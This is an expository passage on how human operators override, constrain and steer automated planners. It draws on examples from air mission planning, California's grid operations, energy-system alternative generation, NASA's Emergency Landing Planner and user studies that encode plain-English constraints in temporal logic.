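Walsh and colleagues give an example from their study of computer planning for the US Air Force. Each day, air planners decide which missions to fly, when, and with which aircraft. At the time of the study, two shifts of planners worked for 24 hours to produce each plan, largely by hand. The test problem had 50 candidate missions, 20 aircraft of five types stationed at eight bases, and four tankers for refuelling. Each mission needed one to seven aircraft and had a value reflecting its priority. The objective was to maximise the total value of the missions flown. The hard constraints covered fuel, the aircraft each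 mission needed, and the time aircraft had to spend on the ground between flights.

A greedy rule schedules the most valuable mission first, then repeatedly adds the next most valuable one that still fits. On 100 small problems with ten missions each, this rule found the best plan 46% of the time, while an exact solver found it every time. On the full problem, the greedy rule took two seconds to find a plan within 17% of optimal. The exact solver needed about ten minutes to find a better plan, and after ten hours it had one within 2% of optimal.

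They then added a soft constraint that penalized missions for mixing aircraft from different bases. If communications are poor, it may help for all the aircraft on a mission to come from the same base or from only a few bases, but nothing in the planner had favored this.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of the missions | 35,111 | 35,111 |
| Average number of bases per mission | 1.9 | 1.4 |

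The total value stayed the same because the original objective counted only the missions flown. If fuel and timing allow, swapping two aircraft of the same type between missions changes the bases involved but not the total value. Many plans therefore have the same score without the penalty, which favors plans with fewer bases per mission.

With ties like these, the threshold c/L is zero because the constraint doesn't make the plan any worse. It is therefore worth adding even when the operator thinks it will probably make no difference. This only helps if the solver can find the equally good plans.

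The penalty didn't lower the plan's total value in the planner's model, but drawing all of a mission's aircraft from one base could have drawbacks that the model leaves out. If bad weather closed that base, for example, the whole mission would have to wait, whereas a mixed group might lose only one or two aircraft. The equal totals also don't prove that the best possible plans with and without the penalty are equally valuable, because after ten hours the solver had not proved that its plan for the full problem was optimal.

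A hard constraint requiring every mission to use a single base would probably have weakened the plan more than a penalty. The 20 aircraft are spread over eight bases, an average of 2.5 per base, and some missions need as many as seven, so the constraint could have made some of the larger missions impossible. With a penalty, the planner can reduce mixing where that is easy and allow it elsewhere, which is consistent with an average of 1.4 bases per mission rather than 1.

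This was a modelling exercise, not a trial with operators. The analysts already knew which problem they wanted to address and wrote the penalty into the program themselves. Nobody had to notice during an operation that communications were failing, or work out under pressure how to express that to the planner. The results also don't include a test of whether missions with fewer bases did better when communications failed. The exercise shows that a planner can return a materially different plan without doing worse on its own objective, but it provides little evidence of how often operators would ask for the right plan.

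The greedy rule also shows why the inequality at the start of this section applies only to exact solvers. Suppose one job is worth 10 points and needs both drones, while two other jobs are worth 9 points each and need only one drone. The greedy rule takes the first job and scores 10. If the operator forbids that job, the rule takes the other two and scores 18. The constraint improves the plan by the planner's own measure, even though the operator had no information that the planner lacked. The same can happen with an exact solver that is stopped early. If adding a constraint raises the score, that is a sign that the first search was poor, and the operator may do better to ask for a longer search than to look for more constraints.

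Walsh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by starting the exact solver from the greedy plan or from a plan supplied by another source, such as a person. The planner would then have a usable plan within seconds and could improve it for as long as time allowed. They also describe how the solver could trade mission value against risk.

### Overriding the optimiser on California's grid

Electricity grids provide evidence from daily operations. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid for most of the state and a market in which software sets which power plants run and how much they produce. The software searches for the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits it has been given. Control room operators can override it.

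CAISO calls the main form of override an *exceptional dispatch*. Its market monitoring department's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) defines this as an instruction that operators issue when they determine that the optimiser's results may not adequately address a particular reliability problem or constraint. For example, the grid needs certain plants to generate or absorb reactive power to keep voltage within safe limits, but the day-ahead market model does not directly include every requirement of this kind. If the model leaves too few suitable plants running, an operator orders one to start up and run at its minimum output. As in the drone example, the operator adds a constraint, in this case "this plant must be on", and the market software then has to find a plan that satisfies it.

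Such overrides are routine but small. In 2025, they accounted for 0.41% of the electricity used in CAISO's area, up from 0.34% in 2024. The monitors estimate that the overrides added about $8.4 million in costs in 2025, compared with $8.7 million in 2024. Of the 2025 total, $6.2 million went to plants that could not recover their start-up and running costs through the market, and $2.2 million paid for energy priced above the market rate.

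These payments are a rough counterpart to the 6 minutes in the drone example. They measure the cost of departing from the optimiser's plan but not the value of avoiding problems, so they don't show whether the operators were right. Preventing a single blackout could be worth more than a year of overrides costs, and some of the overrides may have been unnecessary. About 28% of the energy came from plants whose offers were below the market price. The software would probably have chosen that energy anyway, so the operators' instructions may have made little difference to that share.

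Unlike a drone operator, a grid operator may also have to pay more when it needs a particular plant for reliability, because the plant's owner can charge more if nobody else can provide the same service. CAISO limits what some plants can be paid in these circumstances.

CAISO's more recent figures vary a lot from month to month. Exceptional dispatch fell slightly from 136,833 megawatt-hours in February 2026 to 134,011 in March, while the extra payments went from about $0.46 million to $6.5 million. CAISO describes this change in payments as a decrease, so either the wording or one of the figures is wrong. In April, CAISO paid about $4.3 million for 85,761 megawatt-hours. The volume rose to 99,720 megawatt-hours in May. These monthly payments may not measure quite the same thing as the monitors' annual cost, so their sum can't be reliably compared with the 2025 figure.

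Most of the overrides were not responses to surprises. In March 2026, planned transmission outages accounted for 45% of the volume, tests of power plants for 25% and voltage support for 12%. The staff knew about the planned outages in advance, just as the bakery can predict the Thursday market that is missing from its map. In a test, the operator runs a plant to see how it performs, not to correct a bad plan. The figures are therefore good evidence that operators of a large optimiser regularly have to add conditions that it doesn't handle, but weaker evidence about how well people deal with unforeseen events.

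CAISO's operators can also block an instruction before it reaches a plant. The real-time software sometimes issues instructions that don't match actual conditions, because a sensor reading is wrong or the model describes a plant badly. The monitors give the example of pumped storage plants, which store energy by pumping water uphill. The software doesn't fully represent how these plants operate. In 2025, about 63% of the start-up, shut-down and similar instructions that operators blocked in CAISO's area were orders to shut down. Operators can also block an entire set of results from the market that runs every five minutes. CAISO introduced this option in 2011, partly because bad instructions would often have led plants to worsen a problem that the model didn't include.

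Operators can also change a number that the software already uses, such as the demand that the market has to meet. A higher figure makes the software schedule more supply. In 2025, the average adjustment in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets reached about 1,400 megawatts during the evening peak. In the morning it reached about 770 megawatts, up from a maximum of about 70 the year before. Some of the largest adjustments came on 14 and 15 March, when solar output was unusually low. An operator who worries that some plants won't deliver can use this method without specifying which ones. However, the software treats the extra demand as real, and the monitors found that the evening adjustments contributed to higher prices in the 15-minute market than in the five-minute market.

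CAISO's software also has soft constraints. One requires the market to keep some plants ready to raise or lower their output quickly in case the forecasts are wrong. The software may fall short of this requirement, but each shortfall has a price based on the expected cost of being unable to balance supply and demand. The price rises with the size of the shortfall because a larger shortfall makes an imbalance more likely. Like the penalty of 14p minutes for sending drone 1 into the fog, the price is based on an expected loss, but CAISO calculates that loss from data instead of asking an operator to estimate it.

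If operators keep adding the same constraint, designers can build it into the planner. In May 2026, CAISO introduced a new regional day-ahead market and a new reserve, which the optimiser buys to cover uncertainty in its forecasts. Operators had previously dealt with much of this uncertainty by manually raising the amount of generation that the software had to commit. According to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026), they made such adjustments in 139 hours (19%) of July 2026, down from 452 hours (61%) of July 2025. CAISO attributes the fall to the new reserve and the sharing of resources across the region. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, also found significantly fewer adjustments from May to July than a year earlier.

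A comparison of two summers can't separate the effect of the new market from differences in weather and demand. The direction of the change still makes sense, because forecast uncertainty recurs and there is plenty of data on it, so software can learn to allow for it and operators no longer have to. Operators still made adjustments in 139 hours, during a month that included a regional heatwave and wildfires that put some transmission lines at risk.

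The new market also lets each area's grid operator limit exports to neighbouring areas if it may need the power at home. In CAISO's area, this constraint did not bind in any hour from May to July, so the market would have produced the same results without it.

### What a constraint cannot express

The drone operator had to translate the fog report into the constraint "drone 1 doesn't go to A", much as the bakery's operator had to translate market day into a ban on certain streets. This worked because the fog affected something the planner could already represent.

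Such a translation often loses information. If the fog will lift at noon but the planner can't represent the time of day, the operator can't limit the ban to the morning. If the fog covers only the northern half of A, the operator still has to ban drone 1 from the whole site or not at all. In the three-drone example, if the planner had recorded each drone's camera type, a single rule could have covered all drones with the ordinary camera. Without that record, the operator has to list them one by one, and the list won't cover drones added later.

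A richer vocabulary helps with these problems. Some planners accept conditions about times, types of equipment or the order of events. But someone has to add each term before the operator can use it.

Added constraints can lead the solver to the plan the operator wants, as long as that plan is in X. In the worst case, the operator can specify every assignment, which leaves the solver only one plan. The operator has then done all the planning by hand, and the software only checks whether the plan is feasible. Steering saves effort when one or two conditions rule out the bad plans and the solver can choose well among the rest.

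Adding a constraint cannot give the planner an action it lacks, as with the bakery driver who could have walked. If drone 2's camera is broken and drone 1 has to stay out of the fog, a sensible person might wait an hour for the fog to clear, or ask someone who lives near A to take the photograph. The two-drone planner has neither action. Dropping the requirement to photograph A would let the planner send a drone to B, but the operator would still have to get the photograph of A some other way.

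## Finding alternative plans and comparing them

An operator can't add a useful constraint without some idea of what is wrong with the plan. If the bakery's operator has only a vague feeling that the morning's route is too good to be true, they have nothing specific to forbid. The planner can instead offer several plans, because people can often recognise a better plan before they can state the rule that makes it better. But a solver that lists its highest-scoring plans tends to return near-copies of the first one.

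Suppose that the bakery's van has six possible routes, which the software scores as follows:

| Route | Roads | Estimated minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High Street, Bridge Street, Station Road | 40 |
| 2 | High Street, Bridge Street, Park Road | 41 |
| 3 | High Street, Canal Road, Station Road | 42 |
| 4 | Mill Street, Bridge Street, Station Road | 43 |
| 5 | Mill Street, Canal Road, Park Road | 44 |
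| 6 | Ring road | 52 |

The market is on the High Street again, so the first three routes will fail. The software doesn't know this.

### Excluding the last plan

The simplest method is to solve the problem, forbid exactly that solution, and solve again. Let xᵢ be 1 if a route uses road i and 0 if it doesn't, and let x* be the route to exclude. The new constraint is

Σ (1 − xᵢ) over the roads in x* + Σ xᵢ over all other roads ≥ 1

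The first sum counts the old roads that the new route drops, and the second counts the roads it adds. At least one road has to change. Researchers call this a *no-good* constraint.

The bakery's software would return routes 1, 2 and 3 in that order. An operator who asked for three options would get three ways into the market and would have to ask for a fourth to see Mill Street.

Excluding plans one at a time works better when a problem has only a few choices and each one matters. *Mixed-Initiative Planning for Space Exploration Missions* (Kichkaylo, vanBuskirk et al.) describes software for crewed missions that uses no-good constraints to keep alternatives distinct. In one example, a safety rule requires an airlock check no more than a day before a spacewalk. The planner can reuse a check already on the schedule or add a new one. Reusing a check saves an action but ties the spacewalk to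 the other activity that needed it. The software keeps both versions as separate branches, so the user can develop each one and see how it affects the rest of the schedule.

### Modelling to generate alternatives

*Modelling to generate alternatives* (MGA) searches for a plan that is as different as possible while allowing a small loss on the objective. Brill wrote about optimisation in public-sector planning in 1979, and he and his colleagues published an MGA method with a land-use example in 1982. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on power systems, cites both works.

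*Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) gives two reasons for the method. People may prefer some plans because of factors that are hard to express mathematically, such as political support. Many plans may also score so close to the best one that the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the problem. If the bakery's estimates of driving times are typically off by ten minutes, route 1's four-minute advantage means little.

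The original version, called *hop, skip and jump*, works like this:

1. Find the cheapest plan and record its cost, cost*.
2. Choose a slack s, the share of extra cost that is acceptable.
3. Give each element of the plan a weight wᵢ that grows with its use in earlier plans.
4. Solve a new problem: minimise Σ wᵢxᵢ subject to cost(x) ≤ (1 + s) × cost* and x ∈ X.
5. Update the weights and repeat.

The original objective becomes a constraint, and the new objective is to avoid whatever the earlier plans relied on. With a slack of 10%, the bakery's route may take up to 44 minutes. The second plan is route 5 because it shares no roads with route 1, while routes 2, 3 and 4 each share two. Route 5 also avoids the market, even though nobody has mentioned a market.

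The amount of slack affects which plans qualify. With 10% slack, the ring road is too slow. With 30% slack, the limit is 52 minutes, and the next two plans after route 1 are route 5 and the ring road.

Other versions replace the weights with random ones, which push the search in many directions. Neither approach guarantees that the results cover the possibilities well. *ORACLE* (2025) proposes a method with that guarantee, which approximates the entire set of near-optimal plans from inside and outside until the two boundaries nearly meet. The problem must be *convex*, meaning that any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. The method therefore suits decisions such as how much wind and solar power to build, but not the choice of a route, because a blend of route 1 and route 5 is not itself a route.

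### Diverse planning with a distance measure

MGA fixes the loss and looks for the largest difference. *Diverse planning* can do the reverse, fixing a minimum difference and looking for the best plans that meet it. For that, the software needs a measure of the distance between two plans. A common choice compares their sets of actions, A and B:

distance = 1 − (number of actions in both A and B) ÷ (number in A or B or both)

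The distance between two plans ranges from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they have no actions in common. If we count each road as an action, routes 1 and 2 share two roads out of four, so their distance is 0.5.

A simple procedure starts a list with the best plan, then repeatedly adds the best plan that is at least a distance d from every plan already on it. With d = 0.6, the bakery's operator gets routes 1, 5 and 6. With d = 0.5, the operator gets routes 1, 2 and 3, which all use the High Street.

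Distance measures can miss important differences between plans. In the second list, routes 2 and 4 are equally far from route 1 because each replaces one road, but only route 4 avoids the market. Drabble, Gil and Tate (1994) observe that human planners asked for several plans can tell minor variations from qualitatively different solutions. A formula can do this only if its designers have decided which differences are important. They could, for instance, give more weight to the route into the town centre than to the last street, but they would be guessing where the next unexpected problem will occur.

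### Trading one objective against another

Sometimes the operator knows which objectives conflict but not how to balance them. The *ε-constraint method* limits one objective, optimises the other, and repeats this with different limits. It can find compromises that weighting misses, such as the middle route in the earlier fuel example.

Walsh and colleagues propose applying the method to their air-planning problem. Each mission would have a risk score based on how close it comes to enemy defences or sensors, and the solver would

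maximise total mission value subject to total risk ≤ R and x ∈ X

After each solution, the software raises R by a small amount, ε, and solves again. It keeps the plans that are *nondominated*, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on both value and risk and better on one of them.

Suppose there are three missions and enough aircraft to fly any combination. Mission A has a value of 10 and a risk of 6, B has a value of 6 and a risk of 2, and C has a value of 5 and a risk of 3.

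| Risk limit R | Best plan | Value | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | B | 6 | 2 |
| 5 to 7 | B and C | 11 | 5 |
| 8 to 10 | A and B | 16 | 8 |
| 11 or more | A, B and C | 21 | 11 |

A commander can now see that going from the second plan to the third adds 5 points of value and 3 of risk. The steps between limits have to be small enough that the software doesn't miss useful plans. If it tried only limits of 0, 4, 8 and 12, it would never find the plan with B and C.

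Walsh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a "potential" trade-off curve, not with tested plans. Their method would help a commander whose tolerance for risk had changed. It wouldn't reveal a missile battery that the risk scores left out, because the planner would rate missions near the battery as safe at every risk limit. *Modelling to generate near-Pareto-optimal alternatives (MGPA)* (Finke, Kachirayil and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with MGA for energy planning, so that people can also consider plans close to the trade-off curve.

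### People inside the search

A planner that generates hundreds of alternatives may still miss the kind people want. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) makes this point about MGA and combines MGA with a formal analysis of stakeholders' objectives. A planner can also show people a first batch of plans and use their reactions to guide the next search.

In *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024) used a model of a carbon-neutral Portugal to generate 260 designs costing at most 10% more than the cheapest. They then picked five favourites, each representing a preference such as low energy imports or little use of hydrogen. For each favourite, the software identified features that differed from the average design by more than 15%, such as high offshore wind capacity. It then generated 270 new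 designs that pushed those features further in the same direction.

Lombardi and Pfenninger measured how well each design would serve as a compromise by scoring it on all five preferences with equal weight. About 1% of the original designs came within 25% of the best score, compared with about 18% of the new ones. But they had assumed the five preferences and picked the favourite designs to fit them, rather than having people choose, and then scored the results against the same preferences. The test shows that software can infer some of the preferences behind a choice without an explanation from the person who made it, but not that real stakeholders would agree more easily. The method also worked against one preference, building as little new infrastructure as possible, because pushing technologies to extremes tends to add capacity.

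In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025), 126 residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic town on Svalbard, designed a future energy system for their town in March 2024. They moved sliders for wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen, and the software updated figures for cost, emissions and other effects as they did so. The software had computed 56,050 designs in advance and used them to limit the sliders to combinations that would work.

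Residents consistently chose designs other than the cheapest. Those who said they had prioritised a measure got a better result on it, on average, than those who hadn't, except for heating prices. They were less consistent about money. The median design cost 91% more than the cheapest, but when asked directly, the median resident would accept only 15% more. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that the cost may not have felt real to participants, some of whom may have expected the Norwegian government to pay. An operator comparing plans on a screen may likewise accept a penalty they would refuse if someone stated it plainly.

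Language models let people do this more conversationally. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes an agent that turns a person's remarks into changes to constraints and objectives, calls a solver and presents the trade-offs. The conversation also helps people discover what they want. Testing such systems with people is expensive, so *ParetoChat* (2026) uses an AI agent as a substitute for the decision-maker. The agent's preferences come from a hidden formula, and it learns them only by requesting plans and seeing how each one scores. This allows controlled comparisons of interfaces, but the simulated decision-maker knows nothing about the world beyond what is in the formula, so it could not object, for example, that the High Street is closed.

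### Asking "why not?"

An operator may already have an alternative in mind and want to know why the planner rejected it. Researchers call "Why did you choose A instead of B?" a *contrastive* question. Krarup and colleagues (2021) treat such a question as a constraint. Their software forces B into the plan, solves the problem again and compares the two plans.

In the example with two drones and a foggy site, the operator might ask why drone 2 isn't going to site A. The software adds the constraint that drone 2 goes to A, solves again and reports that swapping the drones would take 6 minutes longer. The original plan stays in force while the operator considers the answer. If those 6 minutes are the only reason for the original assignment, an operator who knows about the fog can see that the planner has not accounted for camera failures.

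If forcing B leaves no feasible plan, the software can report which requirements conflict. It can also work out in advance the conflicts among properties that operators care about. Suppose the bakery's operator wants to avoid Bridge Street, avoid Canal Road and finish within 45 minutes. Any two of these are possible together, but not all three. The software can then answer "Why does the van use Bridge Street?" with "Any route that avoids it uses Canal Road or takes more than 45 minutes", and the operator can decide which of the three to give up.

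In *Interview with David E. Smith*, the NASA planning researcher tells Bercher and Höller that it is difficult to explain why an action is missing from a plan or why an alternative would fail, and that doing so can require further planning. He also mentions a small study in which explanations affected whether pilots accepted a system's results. If a planner's model is faulty, this effect could be good or bad. For example, a convincing explanation may make people more willing to accept a poor suggestion.

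### The Emergency Landing Planner

Smith led a NASA project that applied many of these ideas in a cockpit. When an aircraft is damaged, its pilots may have to choose among dozens of airports while struggling to control it. The project's Emergency Landing Planner gives them a list of runways, ranked from lowest to highest risk, with a route to each.

The planner generates 1,000 points in the surrounding airspace and links each to its 100 nearest neighbours, which gives about 100,000 possible segments. It estimates the risk of each segment from the weather and the aircraft's remaining ability to manoeuvre. For each landing, it also considers wind, visibility, runway length, emergency services and the danger to people on the ground. It then searches for the safest combinations. The whole process takes less than six seconds. The display shows up to five options per page, with symbols for the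 main risks, such as a short runway or low cloud. Pilots can preview a route on the map before they accept it.

In ICAPS's *Proceedings of the Scheduling and Planning Application woRKshop (SPARK'11)* (2011), Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues describe a test of the planner. Five crews of professional airline pilots each spent two days in a full-motion simulator and flew 16 runs. The runs varied in location, weather and damage to the left wing, horizontal tail or vertical tail. Pilots used one of three aids: a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, a ranked list without routes, or the full planner.

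In bad weather, crews generally decided faster with the planner. In a few very difficult cases, they took four or five minutes with it, compared with more than 20 minutes with the basic list. In mild weather, the planner brought no measurable improvement, because the best choice was usually a large airport nearby, which pilots found easily. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the severity of the damage did not affect how useful the planner was. The routes did not significantly improve the speed or quality of decisions, although pilots said they reduced the workload.

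Meuleau and colleagues warn that many of these results are anecdotal. Only five crews took part, and they became familiar with the scenarios and grew tired by the second afternoon.

Pilots were sometimes wrong to reject the planner's first choice. Several crews preferred a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, which the planner had ranked low because of blowing snow and a strong crosswind. Almost all of these crews crashed in the simulator. The planner's top choice had only a 7,000-foot runway but good visibility and a strong headwind, and crews who chose it generally landed safely.

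In other respects, the pilots had knowledge that the planner lacked. They considered how rough the ground was near the approach, which the planner's risk model left out. They also preferred gentler turns and a longer final approach, especially when the aircraft was hard to control. The researchers concluded that they should improve the route planning and give crosswinds more weight when the rudder was damaged.

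NASA later adapted the planner for flights with a single pilot and a ground operator who can help or take control. In his interview with Bercher and Höller, Smith says that his team added the ability to impose constraints, a wider choice of optimisation criteria and more interactive route planning. The software can also evaluate a route that the user has drawn or changed and explain its risks, which partly explains why the planner did not recommend that route. An operator who distrusts the approach over rough ground could then propose a different one and see its risks, but the risk estimate would still leave out the terrain unless someone had added it.

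### When every alternative shares the same fault

All these methods draw their alternatives from the planner's model, so even a long and varied list may not contain the plan the operator needs. The Emergency Landing Planner considered only officially recognised runways, so it could not have suggested a field or a river. In Longyearbyen, some residents wanted nuclear power, a return to coal or lower energy demand, but could not select any of these with the sliders. The researchers had excluded coal because of climate policy and nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too large for the town.

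The model can also rule out a good plan by overestimating how long it takes. If roadworks on the ring road have finished and that route now takes 42 minutes, the bakery's planner will still count it as 52 and exclude it from any search with a slack of 10%.

In reply, a model doesn't have to represent a problem for one of its plans to avoid it. The bakery's software knows nothing about markets, yet three of its six routes stay off the High Street. Suppose that a share q of the acceptable plans avoid the fault and the software picks k of them independently at random. The chance that at least one of them avoids it is

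1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If 30% of the plans avoid the fault, five random picks have about an 83% chance of including at least one good plan. Searching for plans that differ from each other may do better than picking at random, or worse if the search varies the wrong features. If none of the planner's plans avoid the fault, as when the only solution is for the driver to walk, picking more of them won't help.

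Designers can widen the range of alternative plans by using several models. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* describes searching for plans that are near-optimal under several sets of assumptions at once. Meuleau and colleagues developed a prototype that treats parts of its model as uncertain. It can plan to test how slowly a damaged aircraft can safely fly, then choose a shorter runway if the test goes well. Both approaches help with uncertainties that designers have thought of.

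The operator still has to recognise the good plan, and the software may not be able to infer from that choice what was wrong with the others. If the bakery's operator picks route 4, which differs from route 1 only in using Mill Street instead of the High Street, the software could reasonably infer that the High Street is the problem. If the operator picks route 5, the problem could be the High Street, Bridge Street or Station Road. The next replan may also discard the operator's choice, as it may discard a hand edit.

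## Whether people can state the right constraint

An operator can make a choice outlast the next replan by stating it as a constraint. The third and fourth of the five conditions are that the operator puts the constraint in terms the planner accepts, and that the planner then returns a plan that works better in the world. Two experiments have tested these conditions with people who wrote in plain English, and in both the researchers translated the English into a form the planner could use.

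### Linear temporal logic

Many useful conditions concern the order or timing of events, such as "don't return to the bakery until every shop has its bread". *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for conditions like this. As a plan unfolds, the world passes through a sequence of states, and an LTL formula is true or false of the whole sequence. The language adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, give the main ones roughly these meanings:

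- **always x**: x holds in every state.
- **sometime x**: x holds in at least one state.
- **next x**: x holds in the next state.
- **x until y**: y holds at some point, and x holds in every state before that.

The ban on the High Street becomes "always (not on the High Street)", and a delivery to shop C becomes "sometime (shop C has its bread)".

"Until" is easy to get wrong. Suppose the market packs up at two in the afternoon, the planner keeps track of the time, and the operator enters "not on the High Street until two o'clock". By definition, "until" requires two o'clock to arrive during the plan, but the bread round finishes at seven in the morning. Every route therefore breaks the constraint, even those that avoid the High Street. The operator should have entered "always (if it is before two o'clock, then not on the High Street)".

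According to Singh and colleagues, most planners of this kind convert a formula into a small machine that records progress. For "sometime (a photograph of A)", the machine has two positions, "not yet" and "done". The planner then searches over combinations of world state and machine position, and accepts only plans that end in "done". Each two-position constraint can double the number of combinations, so ten of them could multiply it by 1,024.

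One participant in their experiment wrote, "Move UAV1 to cell 4,3 and take picture of T1", where UAV1 is an uncrewed aircraft and T1 is a ship. The researchers encoded this as

sometime-after (UAV1 is at cell 4,3) (UAV1 has a photograph of T1)

The formula means that if the aircraft is ever in that cell, it must have the photograph then or later. This is looser than the sentence, because the aircraft could fly through the cell and take the photograph somewhere else. It could also satisfy the formula by never entering the cell, since the requirement applies only if it does.

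### Six tasks with news the planner could not represent

The fog experiment was one of six surveillance tasks that Singh and colleagues gave to 24 participants, who came from defence science, government and other backgrounds. More than half had a qualification in computer science. In each task, a team of aircraft had to photograph ships, visit certain assets and sometimes deliver pallets. The participants did the following:

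1. They looked at a map showing a baseline plan, which the planner had computed for the ordinary situation.
2. They read an "intelligence update" with news that the planner's model could not fully represent.
3. They worked out a better plan by hand.
4. They wrote down, in English, what they would tell the planner so that it would produce that plan.

The researchers encoded the answers in LTL as soft constraints and reran the planner. To score the results, they built a second model that included the news, as a stand-in for Π′, the actual operating environment. Under the scoring system, which participants never saw, a plan earned 20 points for each goal or preference it met and 10 for each required ordering it kept, and lost 1 point for each action. They also calculated the best possible score.

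| News | Baseline plan | Participants' own plans | Planner with their constraints | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog over part of the map | 72 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 83 |
| One ship is friendly, another is hostile and armed | 65 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 87 |
| Strong headwind for one aircraft | 76 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 92 |
| One aircraft out of service, one ship friendly | 63 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 68 |
| Two aircraft low on fuel | 53 | 58.8 | 58.7 | 70 |
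| Uncertain location of a delivery item | 70 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 80 |

The constraints raised the expected score in every task, by 10.2% on average, and left it 8.2% below the optimum. Nine of the 144 responses did not improve the plan. Only one of those nine made the plan worse, and the person who gave that response had misunderstood the update.

The percentages include points that any sensible plan would earn. Participants' constraints added an average of about 7 points out of a possible 13.5, so they achieved about half the possible gain. They achieved about 80% of it in the fog task but only about a quarter in the task with the armed ship.

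The scores also depend on the researchers' assumptions. The update described a photograph in the fog as unlikely to succeed, but the scoring model used a probability of 50% wherever an update gave no number. A lower probability would have reduced the baseline score and probably made the participants' constraints look more valuable.

### The fog and the armed ship

In the fog task, the planner did slightly better with the participants' constraints than the participants did by hand. Many of them had planned to photograph the ship from one cell and then fly three cells to the next asset. But most of them expressed their knowledge of the fog as a constraint against taking the photograph in certain cells. The planner found another cell from which the aircraft had to fly only one cell to the asset.

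The armed ship task produced the worst result, 18.7% below the optimum. The participants' own plans were 13 points short of the best possible score, and the planner lost another 3 points when it worked from their constraints. In the fuel task, where the shortfall was 16.1%, the participants' plans and the planner's scored almost the same. Most of the loss in both tasks therefore came from the response the participants had chosen, not from how they worded it, so a perfect translator would have recovered little.

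That doesn't necessarily mean they chose badly. They didn't know how plans were scored or, in some tasks, how large the risk was. A participant who put more weight on keeping the aircraft than the scoring model did could have lost points for picking a cautious plan.

The remaining 3 points come from a failure of the fourth condition. Singh and colleagues say the constraints did not control the aircraft as participants had intended, and they believe participants would have corrected the constraints if they had seen the new plans. That seems plausible, but the experiment gave them no chance to.

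### Orders and properties

Singh and colleagues sorted the responses into 32 *control* constraints and 112 *declarative* ones. A control constraint lists steps, such as flying a particular aircraft to a particular cell, taking a photograph there and going on to an asset. A declarative constraint states a property of the plan, such as "no photographs in these cells", and leaves the steps to the planner. Participants used declarative constraints more in the later tasks, either because they had gained experience or because those tasks were different.

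The planner must follow the steps in a control constraint even when they are inefficient. If the operator sends an aircraft to a cell three moves from the next asset, the planner can't save the two wasted moves without breaking the constraint. A declarative constraint allows more plans, but the planner chooses among them by its own score, so the result may not be what the operator had in mind.

The experiment offers only indirect evidence of this surprise. Participants' own plans contained an average of 5.5 actions that were missing from the planner's version in the first three tasks and 6.5 in the last three, when declarative constraints were more common. But a direct comparison of the two types of constraint showed no significant difference, and the later tasks may have differed in other ways.

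Singh and colleagues worry that unexpected plans could reduce operators' trust. In the fog task, the unexpected plan was the better one. Even so, an operator who gets back an unfamiliar plan has to check it from scratch, and faces the same difficulties in noticing a wrong assumption as with the first plan.

### What the experiment made easier

The researchers assumed the first two conditions were met, because they told participants the news and asked them to act on it. Participants had no time limit, and most finished the study in 30 to 40 minutes.

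Experts who knew both LTL and the planner's model also translated the answers, taking about half an hour for each participant's six. An operator working alone might have left out a condition or chosen the wrong LTL operator.

Small differences in what people asked for could also greatly change how long the planner took. In the headwind task, one participant assigned each aircraft to a named ship, and the planner took about a second. Another asked for a single aircraft to photograph both ships, and the planner took three minutes. Planning time for that task averaged more than five minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for the baseline plan. Singh and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of the planner. They also note that soft constraints generally make a problem harder, because the planner can't discard the plans that break them.

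The tasks were too easy to show what steering can do, because people could solve such small problems by hand, at least when they started from a baseline plan. Averaged over all six tasks, the participants' own plans scored 0.3 points higher than the plans the planner produced with their constraints. Steering should have a bigger advantage with fifty missions and twenty aircraft, but this experiment did not test problems that large.

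### Strategies for larger puzzles

*Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies* (Kim, Banks and Shah, 2017) reports an experiment that inspired the surveillance study. Thirty-six participants, mostly students, worked on two problems from an international planning competition, one about flying passengers between cities and the other about assigning observations to satellites. They had 30 minutes per problem to write down a strategy and produce a plan. The researchers then added the strategies to the planner as soft constraints, because a poor strategy entered as a hard constraint could have left the planner with no feasible plan.

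The researchers encoded 53 of the 72 strategies. The others, such as "pass by any bottlenecks", were too vague. For 15 of the 53, they had to add new variables to the planner's model, for example to count how often a satellite's instruments had been calibrated. So at most 38 of the 72 strategies, just over half, fitted the vocabulary that the planner already had. This figure may be more relevant for an operator who can't change the model.

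Even when a strategy is clear, encoding it as a constraint can involve a choice that is easy to miss. One participant wanted every passenger to meet in city 2, and the researchers encoded this as "sometime (every passenger is in city 2)", which requires all the passengers to be there at once. The alternative "for every passenger, sometime (that passenger is in city 2)" would have let them pass through at different times without meeting.

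Kim and colleagues report that the strategies improved plans by 12.6% on average. That figure matches the mean for the four problem versions with statistically significant improvements. The mean for all six versions is 8.2%. In one of the two versions without a significant improvement, the planner had already found the optimal plan, and the strategies made the average result slightly worse.

Unlike the gains in the surveillance tasks, these came from making up for the planner's weak search. Nothing unexpected happened, and the participants had no information that the planner lacked. In one version, their own plans cost less than half as much as the planner's. The experiment still shows that people can give useful advice without being reliable planners. Six of the 72 plans that participants wrote by hand broke a rule or missed a goal, but the planner produced lower-cost plans with those participants'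 strategies than without them.

### Language models as translators

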